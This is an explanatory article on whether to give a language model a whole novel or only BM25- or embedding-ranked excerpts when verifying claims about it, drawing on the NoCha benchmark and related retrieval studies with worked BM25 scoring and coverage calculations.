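# Whole-book prompting versus top-k retrieval for questions about book-length texts

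## Two ways to ask a model about a book

Full-context prompting and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) are the two common ways to ask a language model about a book. In full-context prompting, the user gives the model the entire book along with the question. In RAG, a search program first ranks pieces of the book by how well they match the question, then gives the model only the best few to answer from.

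Claim verification is a convenient task for comparing the two methods because every answer is either right or wrong. The model gets a one-sentence claim about a novel and decides whether it is true or false. In *One Thousand and One Pairs*, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) built NoCha (short for "A Novel Challenge"), a benchmark of such claims, and ran both methods on it.

### Tokens and context windows

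Language models process text as tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. Common words usually take one token, while rare words are split into several. In an example from Cook (2025), in *The difference between tokens and words*, "Chuck" and "trumpet" take one token each, "Mangione" takes two and "flugelhorn" takes four. An English word averages about 1.3 tokens. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the equivalent figure of roughly three-quarters of a word per token, and warns that the count for a given text varies by model. Prompt length is technically limited, and companies bill by the token, so longer prompts also cost more.

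The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a "working memory", separate from what the model learned in training. The model's answer also has to fit in the window.

The size of a model's context window used to determine which method could be used for a novel. According to Google's *Long context*, early models could process only 8,000 tokens at a time, or about 6,000 words, which is a chapter or two. The average novel in NoCha is sixteen times that length. Developers could summarise a book piece by piece, but Google says that answering questions about it "was only possible with RAG".

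Windows then grew to 32,000 tokens and later to 128,000, about the length of one average novel. Google released Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024 with a standard window of 128,000 tokens and let a limited group of customers try a million, as Google's *What is a long context window?* describes. Windows of about a million tokens are now common. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, including up to 922,000 for input, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists one million. Google estimates that a million tokens can hold eight English novels of average length. When the whole book fits easily in the window, nobody has to search it first, so there needs to be a reason to use retrieval.

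### From the book to the prompt

A retrieval pipeline first cuts the book into excerpts (many papers call them chunks or passages), for example at paragraph breaks or after a fixed number of words. A ranking method then compares every excerpt with the query, which in claim verification is normally the claim itself. BM25, the lexical method Karpinska and colleagues chose, scores an excerpt by the query words it contains, giving rarer words more weight. Embedding retrieval turns the query and each excerpt into numerical vectors that represent their meaning, and ranks excerpts by how similar their vectors are to the query's, so an excerpt can rank high without sharing any words with the query.

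The pipeline puts only the k highest-ranked excerpts into a prompt with the claim, and the model answers. It retrieves excerpts once, whereas in multi-round retrieval, or agentic RAG, the model can read the first results and search again.

Karpinska and colleagues used excerpts averaging 285 words, kept the paragraph breaks, and tried k = 5, 25 and 50. They gave the excerpts to OpenAI's GPT-4o in order of rank, so a scene from the end of a novel could come before one from the beginning. Their prompts for the two methods are nearly the same, except that the retrieval prompt uses "excerpts" where the full-context prompt uses "context". In both, they told the model to explain its reasoning in at most a paragraph, then answer TRUE only if the whole statement is true and FALSE if any part is false. Neither prompt offers a third answer, so the model has to pick one of the two even if it finds nothing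 relevant in its excerpts.

Coverage is the share of the book's text that the k excerpts include, and evidence recall is the share of the evidence needed for the answer that they include. A single excerpt can have an evidence recall of 100% with coverage below 1% if it contains all the needed evidence. Excerpts that cover half the book have an evidence recall of zero if all of that evidence is in the other half.

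### Claims written by people who had read the books

NoCha consists of 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 books, nearly all of them novels. The books average 127,324 tokens, or 98,587 words, and range from 49,156 to 336,288 tokens. Sixty-three were published in 2023 or 2024, and the other four are classics such as *Little Women*. The dataset favors new fiction because a model trained on a famous novel, along with decades of summaries and essays about it, may answer from memory, in which case its score doesn't measure reading or retrieval.

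Karpinska and colleagues chose the books by asking 23 annotators, 18 of them freelancers hired through Upwork, which recent books they had already read. The annotators then wrote pairs of claims about those books. They first wrote a true statement about an event or a character, then a false version that differed only in the false detail, so confirming the true claim also refutes the false one. The guidelines called for false claims with some truth in them and ruled out simply swapping in a random name. In about 30% of the pairs, a language model wrote one claim and the annotator wrote the other. Claims average 18 words. Two of the researchers reviewed every pair and took unclear cases back to the annotators. Most books have about 15 pairs, partly because good pairs became much harder to write after the first ten or fifteen.

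The model receives one claim at a time and gets credit for a pair only if it labels both claims correctly. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs it gets right. Random guessing would yield 25% (0.5 × 0.5). A model that strongly favours one label does worse than that. If it answers TRUE to everything, it gets half of the single claims right but none of the pairs. This helps explain how some models in the test scored below 25%. It also explains why scores on single claims overstate a model's ability. GPT-4o, with the whole book in the prompt, labelled 76.7% of single claims correctly but only 55.8% of pairs.

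Human readers find the task easy. For six of the books, Karpinska and colleagues asked a second person who had read the book to label claims, 152 in total. These labels matched the originals in 148 cases (97.4%), but this figure counts single labels and isn't directly comparable to a model's pair accuracy. For pairs, the paper reports agreement on 72 of 76 (94.7%) but discusses only two disputed pairs, which would make it 74 of 76. The difference is small compared with the gap between people and the models of 2024. In one dispute, the second reader was wrong about whether a couple had been engaged for two years or three, a detail that comes up once in the novel. In the other, the original annotator had confused *The Great Gatsby* with its film version.

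### How much text a claim needs

A reader may need anything from a single line to half a dozen scenes to judge a claim. Karpinska and colleagues asked four annotators to record this amount of text, called the evidence scope, for 121 pairs from eight books.

A claim has sentence scope if one or two consecutive sentences are enough to check it. The instructions to the annotators give the example that Trey, Ace's son, welcomes Sonya to the manor. This claim has sentence scope if Trey greets her and introduces himself as Ace's son within a sentence or two. If the same facts emerge over a short conversation, it has passage scope, which extends to three or four paragraphs. A claim has global scope if its evidence is scattered through the book and the reader has to piece it together.

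| Evidence scope | Pairs | Share of pairs | Share of true claims | Share of false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 15 | 12.4% | 18.2% | 13.2% |
| Passage | 48 | 39.7% | 43.8% | 39.7% |
| Global | 58 | 47.9% | 38.0% | 47.1% |

Nearly half of the pairs are global, and only about one in eight resembles the simple lookup that search programs do best. The counting method raises the global share somewhat. Annotators rated the two claims in each pair separately, and the pair took the wider scope because a model must get both claims right. The ratings agreed in 87.6% of pairs. Among true claims, passage scope is the most common. Checking false claims more often requires the whole book, perhaps because showing that something never happened can mean ruling out every place where it might have.

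The annotated sample is also small. It has 15 sentence-scope pairs, so getting one more or one fewer right changes a model's accuracy in that group by almost seven percentage points.

A more serious limit for studying retrieval is that NoCha does not mark where the evidence is in each book. Karpinska and colleagues left this out on purpose, because a mystery may contain hints about the killer long before the scene a reader remembers, and those hints are evidence too. Researchers can therefore use NoCha to test whether a model answers correctly from k excerpts, but not whether the excerpts contain the necessary evidence. They need other data to measure evidence recall.

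### Nusis and the reagents key

The NoCha website shows one full pair of claims, about *The Tainted Cup*, a fantasy murder mystery by Robert Jackson Bennett. Nusis, a character in the novel, is an Apoth, an official who works with plants and reagents. The true claim begins "Despite her skills as an Apoth, Nusis is unable to reverse engineer" and continues with the type of portal opened by a "reagents key" from "Rona's wooden chest". The false claim begins "By using her skills as an Apoth" and says Nusis is "able to" do it. The rest of the wording is identical. The annotator explains that the object is actually the cure for dappleglass poisoning, not a key, so Nusis cannot work out which portal it opens.

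The two claims share all their names and nearly all their nouns, so a word search will tend to return much the same excerpts for both. It should easily find scenes with Nusis, the chest and the key. The outcome of her attempt may be harder to find, because a writer can convey failure without using any word from the claim. The reason for the failure may well come out in a different scene, as revelations in detective stories often do, and that scene need not mention Nusis or the chest.

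One model that Karpinska and colleagues tested labeled the true claim false, with the explanation that the key had not come from Rona's chest. Its response to the false claim did not dispute that detail. Scoring each claim separately would give the model half credit despite an error that a reader of the book would spot at once, whereas pair accuracy gives it none.

*The Tainted Cup* is 162,289 tokens long. In 2024, GPT-4o had a context window of 128,000 tokens, so it could judge the claims about Nusis only through retrieval, whereas Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus could fit the whole novel in its window of 200,000. Because of the same limit, GPT-4o could attempt only 617 of the benchmark's 1,001 pairs with the full book in the prompt, but it could attempt all of them with excerpts.

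### Too little text or too much

A small k risks leaving out the evidence. Suppose the search returns the discovery of the chest but misses the scene in which Nusis gives up. The model then has five or ten excerpts that are full of the right names but give it no basis for an answer. A larger k makes such an omission less likely, and including the full book rules it out. But more text also adds distractors, passages that resemble or surround the evidence without helping to answer the question. A mystery built around poisons and reagents will contain many of them.

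Companies that sell long context windows acknowledge that extra text makes models perform worse. Anthropic states that accuracy and recall degrade as the number of tokens grows, an effect called "context rot", and its engineers report it in all models, though it is milder in some. Google is more optimistic and cites accuracy of up to 99% for finding one piece of information in a long prompt. It concedes that models do less well when they have to find several, and it advises leaving out unneeded text. These firms have little commercial reason to exaggerate the problem, so their admissions deserve some weight.

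However, they rely heavily on needle-in-a-haystack tests, in which an experimenter plants a sentence in a long text, often an unrelated one, and asks the model to find it. The model needs only that one sentence, which is unusually conspicuous. A novel is harder because the distracting passages belong to the same story as the evidence, and many claims require the model to combine evidence from several places.

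No single value of k suits every claim. Five excerpts may be enough to check a claim about Trey's greeting at the manor, and most excerpts beyond those would be a distraction. A global claim could need dozens. Whoever sets k usually has to do so before knowing which kind of claim to expect.

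## How BM25 ranks the excerpts of a book

The model reads the k highest-ranked excerpts. The NoCha experiment ranks them with BM25, a formula that Stephen Robertson and his colleagues developed for document search in the 1990s. BM25 needs no language model and no training on the book. A program counts how often the words of the claim occur in each excerpt, turns the counts into a score, and sorts the excerpts by score.

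### The formula

BM25 treats the claim and the excerpt as bags of words, so word order makes no difference. In the form that Robertson and Zaragoza (2009) give in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, each word of the claim adds this amount to an excerpt's score:

IDF × tf / (tf + k1 × (1 − b + b × dl / avdl))

Here tf (term frequency) is the number of times the word occurs in the excerpt, and IDF (inverse document frequency) measures how rare the word is in the book. The length of the excerpt is dl, and avdl is the average length of all the excerpts. The user picks the constants k1 and b in advance. The constant k1 is unrelated to k, the number of excerpts the model gets. A word missing from the excerpt has a tf of zero and adds nothing to the score.

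For an excerpt of average length, the part in brackets equals 1 and the fraction simplifies to tf / (tf + k1). With k1 set to 1.5, a word that occurs once adds 0.40 of its IDF to the score. Two occurrences add 0.57, three add 0.67 and ten add 0.87, and the fraction never reaches 1. Robertson and Zaragoza call this saturation. They reason that repetition matters only as a sign of what a text is about, and that after a few mentions, further ones reveal little more. An excerpt that contains three equally rare words of the claim once each therefore scores higher than one that repeats a single one of them ten times (1.20 versus 0.87 times their IDF). With a lower k1, the score levels off after fewer occurrences.

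The IDF depends on N, the number of excerpts in the book, and n, the number that contain the word. The 2009 paper defines it as log((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)), here with natural logarithms. An average NoCha novel, cut into excerpts of 285 words, has an N of about 346. A word found in 3 of those excerpts has an IDF of about 4.6. A protagonist's name found in 200 of them has an IDF of −0.31, so an excerpt would lose points for mentioning the main character. This problem is rare in large collections of unrelated documents, where few useful search words occur in more than half of the documents, but a main character's name may occur in more than half of a novel's excerpts. At least one search program uses log((N + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)) instead, which raises the name's IDF to 0.55 and leaves the rare word's at 4.6. The worked example below uses this second version.

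The remaining part of the formula corrects for length, since a long excerpt contains more words of every kind and would otherwise rank too high. How strong the correction should be depends on why a text is long. The counts should shrink in proportion to length if the writer is merely wordy, but not at all if the text covers more material. The constant b sets a compromise between 0 (no correction) and 1 (full correction). With b at 0.75 and k1 at 1.5, a single occurrence of a word adds 0.46 of its IDF to the score of a 200-word excerpt and 0.34 to that of a 400-word one. The correction matters a good deal in a collection that mixes memos with reports, but much less in a book already cut into pieces of similar size.

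The theory behind BM25 does not specify how to set k1 and b. Robertson and Zaragoza report that values of k1 between 1.2 and 2 and of b between 0.5 and 0.8 work reasonably well in many circumstances, and that the best values depend on the documents and queries.

### Scoring the Nusis claim

The claim about Nusis and the reagents key illustrates how these sums work on a novel. The example assumes a book of average length, with 346 excerpts (*The Tainted Cup* would make about 419). The word counts and the three excerpts, each of average length, are made up.

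In the first excerpt, somebody opens Rona's wooden chest and finds the key. In the second, which comes much earlier, Nusis shows a visitor her reagents and talks about her training. In the third, the scene that matters, Nusis turns the key over, puts it down and admits that she has tried everything and learned nothing, but the author calls her only "she" and the key only "it".

| Word in the claim | Excerpts containing it (n) | IDF | Times in "chest" | Times in "visitor" | Times in "failure" |
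|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apoth | 40 | 2.15 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| reagents | 30 | 2.43 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Nusis | 25 | 2.61 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| key | 20 | 2.83 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| chest | 18 | 2.93 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Rona | 15 | 3.11 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| wooden | 14 | 3.17 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| portal | 12 | 3.32 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| skills | 8 | 3.71 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| reverse | 3 | 4.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **BM25 score** | | | **7.59** | **6.23** | **0.00** |

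The table leaves out words like "her" and "to", which occur in almost every excerpt and have an IDF of about zero. To score the chest scene, the program multiplies each word's IDF by the saturation value for its count: 2.43 × 0.40 for "reagents", 2.83 × 0.57 for "key", 2.93 × 0.67 for "chest", 3.11 × 0.57 for "Rona" and 3.17 × 0.40 for "wooden". The results add up to 7.59.

The two high-scoring excerpts establish that the chest, the key and Nusis exist, but not whether she succeeded. The scene in which she fails ranks below every excerpt that contains even one word from the table. An excerpt in which a stranger sits down on a wooden bench, for example, would score 1.27. If the author had written "Nusis" once in place of "she", the scene of her failure would have scored 1.04, which is still lower.

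### Why stories are hard to search by their words

BM25 gives less weight to the names of more important characters, because they appear in more excerpts. One mention of a protagonist who appears in 200 excerpts adds 0.22 points, while one mention of a word that appears in 3 excerpts adds 1.84. The low weight is sensible because a name that occurs on most pages does little to narrow the search, but it means that finding the right excerpts for a claim about the main character depends mostly on the claim's other words.

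Some narrators rarely name themselves. The claims about Ernest, the narrator of *Everyone on This Train Is a Suspect*, a mystery in the NoCha collection, use his name where the book mostly says "I". A search for "Ernest" will tend to find scenes where other people address him or talk about him. Third-person fiction has a milder form of the same problem, since a writer can name a character at the start of a scene and then use "he" or "she" for a page. If a program splits the book in the middle of that page, the second excerpt may contain everything that happens without naming who is involved.

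The rarest words in a claim can be the least helpful, because they may come from the person who wrote the claim rather than from the book. "Reverse engineer" is a modern reader's summary of what Nusis attempts. In the example, an excerpt gets more points for a single "reverse", perhaps in a reference to the reverse of a coin, than for three mentions of Nusis.

Other NoCha claims depend on passages that may share none of the claim's distinctive words. One, about *How to Solve Your Own Murder* by Kristen Perrin, is that Emily Sparrow was pregnant with John's child. Karpinska and colleagues explain that the chapters set in 1966 reveal the pregnancy but leave two possible fathers. Decades later, John confesses to a young woman named Annie, whose mother was Emily's baby, that he is her grandfather. A search for "Emily", "pregnant" and "child" leads to the 1966 chapters, which leave the father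 uncertain, but the confession could be worded without any of those terms.

Abstract claims may contain nothing distinctive to search for. One claim describes Clover, a ghost in Nora Roberts's *Inheritance*, as benevolent. This isn't stated directly in the novel, but readers infer it from how she plays music to cheer up the heroine and tries to protect her. Another claim is that the narrator of the train mystery gives no hint of how the first victim dies until chapter 11. This is false, because the narrator remarks early on that "the inspiration for this book" would come from a drink with the man, who is later poisoned. That remark contains neither "hint" nor "victim", and readers wouldn't recognize it as evidence until they knew about the poison.

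This last difficulty comes from an assumption in the theory. Robertson and Zaragoza assume that a document's relevance can be judged without looking at any other document, though they admit that this is arguable. The assumption is often a fair approximation for separate reports or web pages. Detective novels violate it, because a good clue looks irrelevant until a later chapter explains it, and the program scores the clue's excerpt without reference to that chapter.

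### Nearly the same excerpts for both claims of a pair

The true and false claims about Nusis both contain every word in the table above, so each of the three excerpts gets the same score with either claim. Only excerpts that contain "despite", "unable", "by", "using" or "able" can score differently. If "unable" occurs in 10 excerpts, one occurrence adds 1.40 points to an excerpt's score, enough to change the order of a few neighbouring excerpts. Any excerpt containing "unable" gets these points, even if the word describes someone other than Nusis.

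The other pairs in NoCha follow the same design, so most of them should behave similarly. This helps the experiment because the choice of excerpts gives almost no clue about which claim is true, so a model has to read them to label both claims correctly. This behavior also means that when BM25 misses the deciding scene for one claim, it will usually miss it for the other, and the model then has to judge two contradictory claims from the same uninformative text.

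The overlap is smaller when the false detail is a name. In one false claim about Laura McHugh's *Safe and Sound*, Grace calls Levi to help her dispose of a body, but in the book she turns to his brother, Tyson. A search with that claim gives points for Levi's name and none for Tyson's, although the line that refutes the claim is Tyson's. The true version presumably names Tyson and has a better chance of finding that line. A false claim of this kind can be harder to check than its true counterpart because the search favors excerpts that mention the wrong character.

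### Ranking by meaning

Embedding retrieval addresses the most obvious weakness of BM25, its dependence on shared words. The neural network that produces the vectors has learned from large amounts of text to give passages with similar meanings similar vectors, so a scene in which a woman gives up on a puzzle can have a vector close to that of the phrase "unable to reverse engineer".

In practice, embedding models still respond strongly to shared words. Thai, Chang and colleagues (2022) tested this with *RELiC*, a dataset of passages from literary criticism, each with one quotation removed that the search program has to find in the novel. In a smaller version of the task, they used 200 passages about *Pride and Prejudice* and offered three candidates for each: the real quotation and the two wrong passages that BM25 ranked highest, which shared words with the critic's prose. Guessing would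 get 33% right. Of four embedding models that had no training on criticism, three scored between 11% and 25.5%. The fourth, ColBERT, which compares texts word by word instead of representing each as one vector, scored 38.8% at best. Among people with degrees in English literature, at least two out of three picked the right quotation 93.5% of the time.

In one example, a critic writes that Elizabeth, visiting Darcy's house, is caught up in a "fantasy of possession". The missing quotation is her thought that she might have been mistress of the place. BM25 gives a higher score to a line about a "lucky recollection" that saved her from regret, because the critic paraphrases that line in the next sentence. An embedding model that Thai and colleagues trained on their own data picked the right passage.

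Pronouns remain a problem even for the trained model, since it turns each passage into a vector without seeing the text around it. Thai and colleagues asked it for places where Elizabeth shows frustration with her mother, and were impressed that it returned first-person lines that never mention Elizabeth. The top two include "My mother means well; but she does not know", but Elizabeth's sister Jane speaks both of them in the novel. Both passages express the right feeling about the right mother, but neither identifies the speaker. If the claim being checked were that Elizabeth said such a thing, these excerpts would mislead the model reading them unless it detected the mistake.

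Later systems try to supply the missing context. Some compute an excerpt's vector together with its neighbouring text. *Mindscape-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation for Improved Long Context Understanding* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds context to the query instead. GPT-4o summarises every excerpt and then combines the summaries into one for the whole book, which the embedding model reads along with the question. In tests on detective novels in English, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a general-purpose model, found 24% of the evidence passages in its top three excerpts, 34% in its top five and 49% in its top ten. Training it to find evidence in stories raised the top-ten figure to 61%, and adding the summary as well raised it to 70%, which still leaves out almost a third of the evidence.

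The comparison doesn't include BM25, so it doesn't show whether BM25 or embeddings work better for detective fiction. Embeddings should work better when a claim paraphrases a scene. BM25 is the safer choice when the claim contains an unusual name or object that the book mentions only a few times, such as Rona's chest, because it scores the exact match regardless of what else the excerpt is about.

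### Recall on literary text

The full version of the *RELiC* task is BM25's hardest test on fiction. It has 78,574 items about 79 works, nearly all of them novels or novellas. For each item, BM25 ranks every passage in the quoted book that has as many sentences as the missing quotation, an average of 4,888 passages. Recall at 10 is the share of items for which the right passage ranks in the top ten.

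| Ranking method | Recall at 10 | Recall at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| BM25 | 6.7% | 19.7% |
| DPR (embedding) | 6.6% | 22.2% |
| c-REALM (embedding) | 7.1% | 21.7% |
| ColBERT (embedding, word by word) | 11.0% | 27.9% |
| dense-RELiC (embedding, trained on the task) | 32.4% | 60.8% |

These are the best results for each method across different amounts of surrounding criticism. BM25 does far better than chance and about as well as two of the embedding models, but it leaves the right passage out of the top hundred four times out of five. Training on the task made much more difference than whether a method matched words or compared vectors. Thai and colleagues tuned BM25's constants on separate items and chose a k1 of 0.5 and a b of 0.9, both outside the usual ranges. Passages of a sentence or two seldom repeat a word, which may be why a low k1 suited them.

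*RELiC* is a harder test than NoCha would be, so its 6.7% is not the chance that BM25 finds the evidence for a NoCha claim. *RELiC*'s quotations average about 40 words, against 285 for a NoCha excerpt, so ten of its passages are a tiny part of a novel. Only one passage counts as correct, even when another would support the critic equally well. Critics also mostly interpret. In a sample of 200 items, 151 quotations supported a general claim about the work and only 31 supported a retelling of the plot, which is closer to what NoCha's annotators wrote. The reason for the low scores still applies to NoCha, though. All the candidates come from one story and share its characters and places, so matching those words does little to separate the right passage from the rest.

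### Finding the right book is a different task

BM25 often does well on tests that ask a program to pick a document out of a mixed collection, but its scores there are a poor guide to how well it searches a single novel. Hakari-Bench's *NanoBIRCO / NanoBIRCORelic*, a smaller version of the *RELiC* task, has 100 queries and 5,023 passages from several works, including books by Austen, Melville and Orwell. BM25 puts the right passage in its top ten for 23% of the queries and in its top hundred for 59%. These rates are about three times those in the single-book test, which has a similar number of candidates. A small embedding model gets 13% and 66%. Names are more useful in a mixed collection, since "Ahab" rules out every passage by Austen but very little within *Moby-Dick*. The two tests use different queries, however, so part of the difference in BM25's rates may have other causes.

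The IDF formula shows the same effect. Suppose *The Tainted Cup* shared an index with seven other novels of average length in which Nusis never appears. Her name would occur in 25 of 2,768 excerpts instead of 25 of 346, and its IDF would rise from 2.61 to 4.69. The IDFs of "chest" and "wooden", which turn up in any novel, would barely change. The extra weight on "Nusis" would help the program pick the right book but not distinguish one Nusis scene from another.

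Searching a series is harder than searching a collection of unrelated books because the volumes share characters. In *MiA-Signature*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) merged eight Miss Marple novels into one searchable text and five Hercule Poirot novels into another. They also merged 37 books from NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, into 11 more series. They then ran one embedding model on the same questions, first with only the right book in the index and then with the whole series.

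| Questions | Recall at 10, single book | Recall at 10, whole series |
|---|---|---|
| Detective novels, English | 40.0% | 38.0% |
| Detective novels, Chinese | 56.0% | 48.0% |
| NarrativeQA | 61.0% | 55.5% |

Recall fell in all three sets. The drop in English is slight, about three of the 150 detective questions, but the drops in the other two sets are more convincing. The top ten excerpts are now drawn from several books with similar scenes, so an excerpt about Miss Marple at the vicarage may come from the wrong book. The experiment didn't include BM25, which might lose less recall on names that appear in only one volume, but just as much on Marple's name, which recurs across the series. When a claim comes with the title of its book, as in NoCha, there is no reason to search the rest of the series.

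The percentages can only be compared within one experiment. The embedding model in this test scored 61% on English detective novels in the 2025 paper, without the summary, but scores 40% here even with a single book in the index. The 2026 test uses 13 novels from series, and differences in how the questions were selected or the text was split could explain the gap.

One of the Marple questions asks how a woman named Dora died. The scenes around her death mention the party, the bedside bottle and a pill that wasn't aspirin, and three of the four systems that Li and colleagues (2026) traced answered that Dora took poison. The correct option is that her hostess had swapped the pills. Choosing it requires knowing that the hostess, whom everyone calls Letitia Blacklock, is really Charlotte, who has taken her dead sister's name. Li and colleagues chose the case to showcase their own system, which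 got it right on a second search. But it is a fair example of why mysteries are hard for any ranking method, because a passage about Charlotte's motive doesn't look like an answer to a question about Letitia's guest until someone has worked out that the hostess is Charlotte.

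## How much of the book k excerpts cover

When a ranking method puts the evidence too low on its list, the simplest remedy is to raise k. The share of the book that a larger k adds depends on the lengths of the excerpts and the book.

### Coverage in NoCha

The formula for coverage is:

coverage = k × excerpt length / book length

With excerpts of 285 words, as in the NoCha experiment, the model reads 1,425 words at k = 5, 7,125 at k = 25 and 14,250 at k = 50.

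| Book | Words | k = 5 | k = 25 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Same Time Next Year* (shortest) | 38,023 | 3.7% | 18.7% | 37.5% |
| A book of average length | 98,587 | 1.4% | 7.2% | 14.5% |
| *The Tainted Cup* | 119,350 | 1.2% | 6.0% | 11.9% |
| *The Eye of the Bedlam Bride* (longest) | 257,445 | 0.6% | 2.8% | 5.5% |

Karpinska and colleagues report slightly higher figures for k = 50, an average of 17% and a maximum of 39%. The averages differ mostly because they were calculated differently. The 14.5% in the table is the coverage of a book of average length, whereas the 17% is the average of the books' coverages, which short books raise more than long books lower. For example, 50 excerpts cover 28.5% of a 50,000-word novel and 9.5% of a 150,000-word novel, an average of 19%, but only 14.3% of a 100,000-word novel, the average length of the two. Calculating coverage for each book in NoCha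 from its word count gives an average of about 16%. The remaining gap, and the gap between the maximums of 37.5% and 39%, would both disappear if the retrieved excerpts averaged just under 300 words instead of 285.

The formula assumes that excerpts don't overlap. Many pipelines repeat the end of one excerpt at the start of the next, so that a sentence at the boundary appears whole in at least one of them. *Pursuing Best Industrial Practices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Medical Domain* (2026) describes adjacent 256-token excerpts that share 64 tokens. Two adjacent excerpts then cover 448 tokens of the book instead of 512, so the formula overstates the coverage whenever both are among the top k.

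### What a ranking adds to coverage

If a program picked excerpts at random, its expected evidence recall would equal its coverage, since the evidence is as likely to be picked as any other part of the book. For a NoCha book of average length, five random excerpts would contain 1.4% of the evidence on average. Ranking the excerpts can improve recall a great deal over random selection when k is small, but it adds nothing when the k excerpts cover the whole book.

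Taguchi, Maekawa and Bhutani (2025), in *Efficient Context Selection for Long-Context QA*, measured recall at several levels of coverage on the HoloBench benchmark. Its questions, such as which Californian colleges have over 10,000 students, require collecting many facts. Each text is 100,000 tokens long, and the experimenters can set how much of it is relevant. An embedding model ranked excerpts of about 40 tokens each.

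| Share of the text kept | Recall, 5,000 relevant tokens | Recall, 10,000 | Recall, 25,000 | Recall, 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.1% | 6.5% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 51.9% | 31.8% | 14.1% | 7.5% |
| 10% | 66.7% | 59.1% | 28.8% | 15.4% |
| 25% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 68.1% | 39.6% |
| 50% | 86.8% | 87.3% | 86.9% | 76.9% |

With 10% of the text kept, recall falls from 67% when there are 5,000 relevant tokens to 15% when there are 50,000. Much of this fall is unavoidable, because 10,000 tokens can hold at most a fifth of 50,000 relevant ones. The ranking achieves 15.4% recall in that case, compared with 20% for a perfect ranking and 10% for a random one. With 5,000 relevant tokens, all the evidence would fit, but the ranking places a third of it too low to be included. Keeping 50% of the text instead of 25% adds only eight points in this column, because the remaining evidence ranks very low.

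Recall also varies with the kind of question. In the same study, keeping about 0.7% of the text recalled 69% of the relevant excerpts for HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from Wikipedia. The figure was 26% for Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into a search engine. Keeping about a third of the text raised recall to 95% for HotpotQA and 69% for Natural Questions.

### Claims that need several pieces of evidence

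Average recall can be high even when the model often lacks some of the evidence it needs. Suppose a claim depends on m pieces of evidence, and the search finds each piece independently with probability 0.8. The probability of finding all of them is 0.8^m, which is 80% for one piece, 51% for three and 33% for five, although expected evidence recall is 80% in every case. To find all five pieces 80% of the time, the search would need to find each one with a probability of about 96%.

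Treating the pieces of evidence as independent is a simplification. Two pieces may be in the same excerpt, or in scenes that mention the same names, so a search that finds one tends to find the other. In the extreme case, the search finds either all five pieces or none, and the model has the complete set 80% of the time. But the search returns only k excerpts, so several scenes about Rona's chest could fill the list and push out the one in which Nusis fails.

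Some pieces can also be harder to find than others. The full claim says that Emily Sparrow was pregnant with John's child and disappeared in 1966. A search might be certain to find the pregnancy and the disappearance, but have only a 40% chance of finding John's confession decades later. The average probability is still 80%, but the model gets all three pieces 40% of the time, instead of the 51% expected if each piece independently had an 80% chance.

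The search is more likely to find a plot point that the characters keep discussing than one that comes up once. If either of two scenes is enough to establish a fact, and the search finds each scene half the time, it finds at least one of them 75% of the time, again assuming independence.

### A few long excerpts or many short ones

A budget of 1,024 tokens fits one excerpt of that length or four of 256 tokens each. Longer excerpts are more likely to include both a pronoun and the name it refers to. Shorter ones let the search draw on more parts of the book, and each one's vector is less affected by unrelated text.

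Bhat, Rudat and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Chunk Size For Long-Document Retrieval*, tested five lengths from 64 to 1,024 tokens, without overlap. They counted a search as successful if one of the top excerpts contained the text of the answer. On NarrativeQA's stories, which averaged about 52,000 tokens, the top-ranked excerpt contained the answer 4.2% of the time at 64 tokens and 10.7% at 1,024. They concluded that stories need long excerpts. However, the longer excerpt gives the model sixteen times as much text. Comparing their results at equal budgets reverses the conclusion:

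| Total text | Four excerpts | Two excerpts | One excerpt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 10.0% | 8.1% | 7.9% |
| 512 tokens | 12.6% | 12.2% | 8.9% |
| 1,024 tokens | 17.0% | 13.6% | 10.7% |

These are the results for Stella, one of two embedding models in the study. The other, Snowflake, scores lower, but the options rank in the same order. A budget of 1,024 tokens covers about 2% of an average story, so the four short excerpts contain the answer more than eight times as often as randomly selected text would.

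Shorter excerpts sometimes do worse, though. On technical support questions, whose answers averaged 47 tokens, one 256-token excerpt contained the answer 40% of the time, while four 64-token excerpts contained it 14% of the time. Many of the short excerpts probably cut the answer in two. If the cuts fall at random, a 47-token answer has about a 28% chance of fitting within one 64-token excerpt, compared with 82% for a 256-token one. The same problem affects NoCha claims with passage scope. Evidence 200 words long would fit within one 285-word excerpt only about 30% of the time. Otherwise, two neighbouring excerpts would both have to rank high. Cutting at paragraph breaks may help, but only if no cut falls inside the passage.

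The test also overstates how well short excerpts do, since it checks only for the answer's text. An excerpt that reads "he had sold the house" counts as a success even if it doesn't show who "he" is.

There is little evidence on novels specifically. In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) checked claims from model-written summaries of novels against the top five BM25 excerpts. Each excerpt was up to 256 tokens long, so the five covered at most 1,280 tokens, or about 1% of an average book in their collection. Longer excerpts improved the results, although giving the model the whole book still worked better for spotting false claims. If they kept k at five throughout, as they appear to have, the longer excerpts also increased the total amount of text, which alone may explain the improvement.

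*The Effect of Text Chunk Size on Retrieval-Augmented Generation Performance* (Garrido-Lestache Belinchon and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026), a small study, reports contrary evidence. On a narrative text, single sentences ranked far better than paragraphs, pages or chapters, scoring 0.294 on a scale where 1 means that the first result always contains the answer. This is weak evidence because the study used questions written by ChatGPT and a language model to judge relevance, and its conclusion recommends larger excerpts for narratives, contrary to its own result.

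A pipeline can avoid part of the trade-off by searching short excerpts and giving the model longer ones. In the medical system's "small2big" method, the program ranks 128-token segments, then returns the 256-token excerpt around each one. The short segment allows a precise match, and the surrounding text may supply a name the segment lacks. Coverage then depends on the length of the longer excerpts, which the model reads.

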